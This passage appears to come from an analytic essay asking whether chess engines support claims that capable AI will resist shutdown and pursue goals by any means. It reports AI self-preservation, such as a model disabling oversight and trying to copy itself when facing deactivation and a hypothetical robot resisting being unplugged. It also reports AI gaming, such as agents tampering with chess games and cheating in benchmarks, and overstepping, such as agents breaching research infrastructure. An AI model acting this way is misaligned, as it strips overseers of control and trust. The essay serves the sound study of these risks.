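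Stockfish persists in whatever goal it has at the moment but does nothing to prevent that goal from being changed. MIRI's conclusion about interference requires a system that does both, and chess engines are not an example.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) describes a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it expects its owner to keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in its utility function counts murder as bad.

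The robot would also resist an attempt to make it play both chess and checkers, since it would then play less chess. It would try to get more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and could break into computers and rob banks to do so.

A calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the robot wins nine games a day and would run for another 1,000 days if nobody interfered, but its owner plans to unplug it tonight. If it lets him, it wins no more games, but if it resists with only a 1% chance of success, it can expect 0.01 × 9,000 = 90 more wins. If it fails, it is no worse off, because the owner was going to unplug it anyway.

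The calculation relies on three things that Stockfish lacks. The robot's utility function counts future games, whereas the payoff in chess covers one game. The robot also has a model of the world that includes its owner and the plug, and it can take actions that affect them.

Whether a chess robot has a reason to stay switched on depends heavily on its utility function. Suppose it receives the ordinary payoff for the current game, and an abandoned game counts as a draw. If the robot is winning, it has a reason to stay on until the game is over, but no reason to start another. If it is losing, it would prefer its owner to switch it off, because a draw is better than a loss.

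It is easy to infer that a system that wants to play chess will avoid being switched off. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to friends. It is harder to say which systems the inference applies to. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that programmers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space, the game of chess. The post argues that the goal has no meaning outside that space, so more computing power can't lead the program to pursue it there.

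The post accepts that the argument would apply to a system with more options. It says that if we taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, we shouldn't be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. This is close to Omohundro's view, since his robot can also act outside the game. The main disagreement is over whether such a machine is still a good example of a chess program.

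### Goals that agree on every legal move

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post responding to MIRI's essay, argues that "trying to win" describes a chess engine only within the domain of legal chess moves. The post accepts that engines optimise winning, or something close to it, when they choose among legal moves. But an engine doesn't look for more games to win, and if its opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims the game nor starts making illegal moves itself.

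Let U be the payoff, and let V be any function of what happens off the board, such as 1 if the computer stays on and 0 if it doesn't. If no legal move affects V, an engine that maximises U + V chooses the same moves as one that maximises U. The moves would still be the same if we reversed V, so that it was 1 when the computer was turned off and 0 when it stayed on.

Here are four goals that would be hard to tell apart from the moves of ordinary games, together with what each would lead a more capable system to do if it understood its surroundings:

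| Goal | If the operator wants to switch it off | If it could tamper with the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win this game by legal moves | Resists only if it gains from finishing the game | Leaves the game alone |
| Win as many games as possible by legal moves | Resists | Leaves the game alone |
| Have the computer record a win | Resists until the computer has recorded one | Tampers |
| Return a good move for the position it receives | Doesn't resist | Leaves the game alone |

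The author argues that only a few of the utility functions that fit an engine's moves would look like "trying to win" in the wider world, and that training has no mechanism for selecting those. Their rarity isn't decisive by itself, because training doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit. Many functions also agree on every position in an engine's training and disagree about new ones, yet engines play new positions well. The author's claim about training is a better reason, because nothing off the board affected the engine's reward, and a network that used some of its capacity to model its surroundings would have less left for chess.

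Some of the post's other evidence is weaker. The author calls it odd to describe an engine as trying to win when it receives no reward for winning after training. But Leela's search code still assigns checkmate its exact value in every game, so that value still influences its moves. The author also says engines don't bait weaker opponents, which is true of ordinary engines but less true of the versions of Leela that give odds.

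### Why engines are harmless

One reader replied that MIRI had claimed a superhuman AI would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is at chess, not that Stockfish itself would become dangerous. A MIRI staff member who had worked on the essay agreed, and had never heard anyone say that enough optimisation would make a chess bot dangerous. The staff member thought chess systems are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people can list them all in advance and check that none is harmful, not because the systems lack goals.

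A chess engine's output gives a starting square, a destination square and, when a pawn promotes, the piece it becomes, so there are fewer than 2,000 possible outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens, too many for anyone to check.

According to the post, this is the wrong criterion, and the narrowness of the training matters more. The author argued that someone could train a language model to play chess very well without it acquiring a desire to win that affected anything else it did.

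These replies answer different questions. The staff member explains why an engine can't do harm, but the number of outputs isn't quite the right measure, since a program that decides whether to launch a missile has only two. Chess moves are harmless because of what they can affect, not how few there are. The author's criterion is about whether the engine has a goal that reaches beyond chess. A system could have such a goal and lack the means to pursue it.

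We can't tell from chess engines whether harmless outputs or narrow training matters more, because the engines have both. To find out, we would have to look at systems with broader training that can do more than move pieces.

The staff member also said that the chess example was meant only as an existence proof. It works well as one, because chess engines refute the claims that AI will never outperform humans at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue a goal reliably over a long time. However, *The Problem* also predicts that an AI with all the key aspects of human intelligence will be as ruthlessly effective in the real world as Stockfish is at chess. An existence proof can't show what most capable systems will be like, so MIRI relies on its claim about long tasks to support this prediction.

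### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares gives a fuller version of this claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This resembles the robustness criterion discussed earlier and makes no claim about what happens inside the AI. One of his examples is a blender. We wouldn't normally say it wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

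On this definition, a chess engine wants to checkmate its opponent. Soares argues that being able to carry out long tasks is almost the same thing as wanting. Nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong during a large engineering project, so whoever carries it out has to keep finding new ways to reach the original goal. If they changed goals at each obstacle, they would never finish. He thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to become good at such projects without wanting more things in this sense.

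Paul Christiano, who also researches AI alignment, accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". He argued that a system might be very good at saying which action would best achieve X without wanting X in any sense that matters for AI risk, and that it might answer equally well if asked how to achieve Y. He pointed out that language models already suggest ways around obstacles when a user asks for help with a task, and that the user can change the task by writing a different prompt. The arguments for AI risk require more than this ability, because they assume that people can't control what an AI wants or test it properly.

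Stockfish illustrates Christiano's point because it will look for the best move for either side. A person who types in the opponent's moves and plays the engine's replies will beat almost anyone. Together, the person and the engine want to win, in Soares's sense, but the person decides whether to continue the game.

Soares gave a possible answer in an earlier comment, arguing that in a complicated world nobody can ask an AI for a complete plan and check it beforehand. Even in chess, people have to keep running the engine as the game goes on. Another participant replied that a person could ask for the best action again at each step. Chess players who analyse with engines already do this. Whether it would be fast enough for other work, and whether the person would understand the answers, depends on the task.

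Christiano expected more powerful AI to want things. He thought a system that got high reward in many different situations was likely to want reward, or something that usually went with it. But he expected this tendency to increase with general competence, not specifically with the ability to do long tasks.

Katja Grace (2022) questions a different part of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointing out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every good opportunity to do so. A thermostat tends to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and a better one might also control the windows. Only a system close to a perfect utility maximiser would upgrade the house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep the room at that temperature.

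Grace uses the term *pseudo-agents* for systems that push towards a goal without being utility maximisers. Every real system is a pseudo-agent, because perfect maximisation would take too much computation, but some are much further from maximising than others. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy the house reliably without looking for new ways to keep it tidy or trying to improve itself.

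Soares could reply that such rules work only as long as nothing unexpected happens. Endgame tables have this weakness, since they play perfectly only until someone changes the rules of chess. But systems that search and adapt can also ignore useful opportunities. Stockfish does both and still passes up traps that would improve its chances against a weak opponent, so it is an example of Grace's point as well as MIRI's.

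Grace also doubts that companies would want the most goal-directed systems they could build. If these systems are hard to control, their side effects will harm the people who use them. She notes that employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Her argument does not rule out danger, because users may accept side effects that mostly harm others.

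Chess supports the idea that sticking to a goal helps when a plan is likely to meet many surprises. But it can't show how far that persistence would extend in a system that knows about more than its task. An AI could keep trying to finish a piece of software despite repeated setbacks and still stop when its user asks. We would have to study general AI systems to learn whether that combination is common, or whether it lasts as systems become more capable.

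### Goals that coincide during training

Soares also claims that an AI may end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it for. Someone observing early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that humans wanted other things, which had usually led to descendants in the past.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a program trained to run and jump through levels of the video game CoinRun, with a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities while pursuing something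 other than the coin.

The experiment shows that success in training can leave the goal undetermined. It doesn't suggest that the learned goal will be more ambitious than the intended one, since going to the end of a level is no more dangerous than collecting a coin. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the error much less common, but this remedy works only if developers know which two goals to separate.

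Soares adds that an AI good at overcoming obstacles will regard an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. A later review of his post lists three ways to avoid this:

- The AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other goal when they conflict.
- Its developers might build the goal so that turning against people never seems a good way to achieve it.
- People might decide not to build AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, and keep humans in the loop instead.

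The first would work for Omohundro's robot. If we subtracted 1,000 from its utility whenever it resisted its owner, the 90 extra wins would no longer make resisting worthwhile. MIRI would reply that nobody knows how to put such a term into a trained network and be confident it will hold in new situations. CoinRun is some evidence for this, because its developers failed to instil even the goal of collecting a coin.

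### Language models that leave the board

Language models that can run commands on a computer are a better test than engines, because they can do things that aren't chess moves. In early 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research told seven language models to win against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them. According to TIME, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models didn't try unless the researchers gave them hints.

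Palisade's researchers warned that the figures were approximate, because companies change their models without telling users. o1-preview's rate of cheating fell after preliminary tests, possibly because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards.

At one point o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This could mean that it wanted to win by any means, or that it was trying to do what the researchers had asked and took the instruction too literally. The second reading is more plausible when the task is impossible, since a model may infer that nobody expects it to win by ordinary play.

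*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current AI agents in a way that avoids some of these problems. The agents had to win chess or Go games from a favourable position against another model, so the task didn't look impossible, and the instructions made clear that they should play the games themselves. Trying to get help from a game engine counted as cheating. *CheatBench* also included nine other kinds of task, such as writing a story for an interviewer or preparing documents for a client.

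| Agent | Cheating in board games | Average over all ten kinds of task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

These results show that a general system sometimes pursues a win by means other than legal moves, which no ordinary chess engine can do. They don't suggest that every capable system will. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated in board games but always did when preparing documents for clients, so "it will do anything to succeed" describes both its games and its overall behaviour poorly.

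The rate of cheating also depended on the prompt's wording. Phan and colleagues repeated an earlier chess test whose prompt told agents to beat the "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When they changed this sentence to ask for a demonstration of chess ability with other players, the rate of cheating fell sharply. An agent that cared only about winning would have had the same reason to cheat under both prompts. The drop makes more sense if many agents used the wording to work out what was allowed.

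The software through which an agent uses its tools also affected how often it cheated. Replacing Muse Spark's usual software with a general-purpose program raised the model's rate of cheating in board games from 50% to 94%. The same change lowered the rate for another model, Kimi K3, from 31% to 14%. A goal attributed to a language model may therefore hold only for a particular combination of model, prompt and software.

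*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested another prediction, that models should cheat more against stronger opponents if they cheat because they want to win and fear they will lose. The researchers had five models play Battleship, an auction game and a word game against copies of themselves, and told them that the opponent was very weak, very capable or cutting-edge. For most models, the description changed the rate of cheating by less than one standard error. This is only weak evidence against fear of losing as the main cause, because each combination had few runs and the models may have paid little attention to the description.

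Training seems to matter more. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, regard Palisade's chess experiment as a single toy setting, and built eight others in which a model could get a high score by doing something its users didn't intend. In one, a model acting as a salesperson could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of models, in which the second model was the first with further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The further training made such behaviour 32% to 170% more frequent.

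This is better evidence for MIRI's concern than anything in chess, because the training rewarded results and the models became more willing to get them in unintended ways. It also fits Christiano's suggestion that systems trained on reward come to pursue reward or something close to it. But the rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding tasks and only 43% in the others. Much of the training had involved code, so part of what the models learned may have been habits that worked in coding exercises rather than a general tendency to pursue high scores.

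A low rate of cheating can also mean that a model lacks the skill to cheat, as with the block-stacking tests that compared models' results with their abilities. Phan and colleagues found that the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer opportunities to cheat than current models. But the older models were also less likely to cheat after discovering one, so skill doesn't explain the whole difference.

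### Choosing between motives

To directly confirm MIRI's claim about interference, an AI would have to resist people who want to change or stop it, not just cheat at a game. TIME mentions an experiment from December 2024 in which o1-preview, facing deactivation, disabled oversight mechanisms and tried unsuccessfully to copy itself to a new server. To interpret such a result, we would need to know how often it happened and what the model's instructions were, because a model told to achieve its goal at all costs might only be following that instruction.

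One setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built shows how an experiment can narrow down the motive. A model sorts a user's email and can tell the user to ignore a message. In one version, a colleague recommends replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model itself, and in the other, an assistant for the messaging program Slack. If the model classes all such recommendations as a waste of time, it would tell the user to ignore both messages equally often. If it does so more often for the one about itself, it is treating its own replacement differently. It might still be protecting its ratings rather than its existence, and separating those motives would take another pair of messages.

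A model's written reasoning can help identify its motive but isn't always reliable. In one of Phan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs because this would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in its next step.

Investigators face the same problem outside experiments. Phan and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during an evaluation with reduced safeguards, compromised research infrastructure and then breached a separate company, Hugging Face. They report that OpenAI's account identified reward gaming as a contributing factor, so there may have been other motives. An agent might have done this because it wanted a higher score or because it thought breaking in was part of its task. If nothing outside the test could affect the score, only the score-seeking agent would have less reason to break in.
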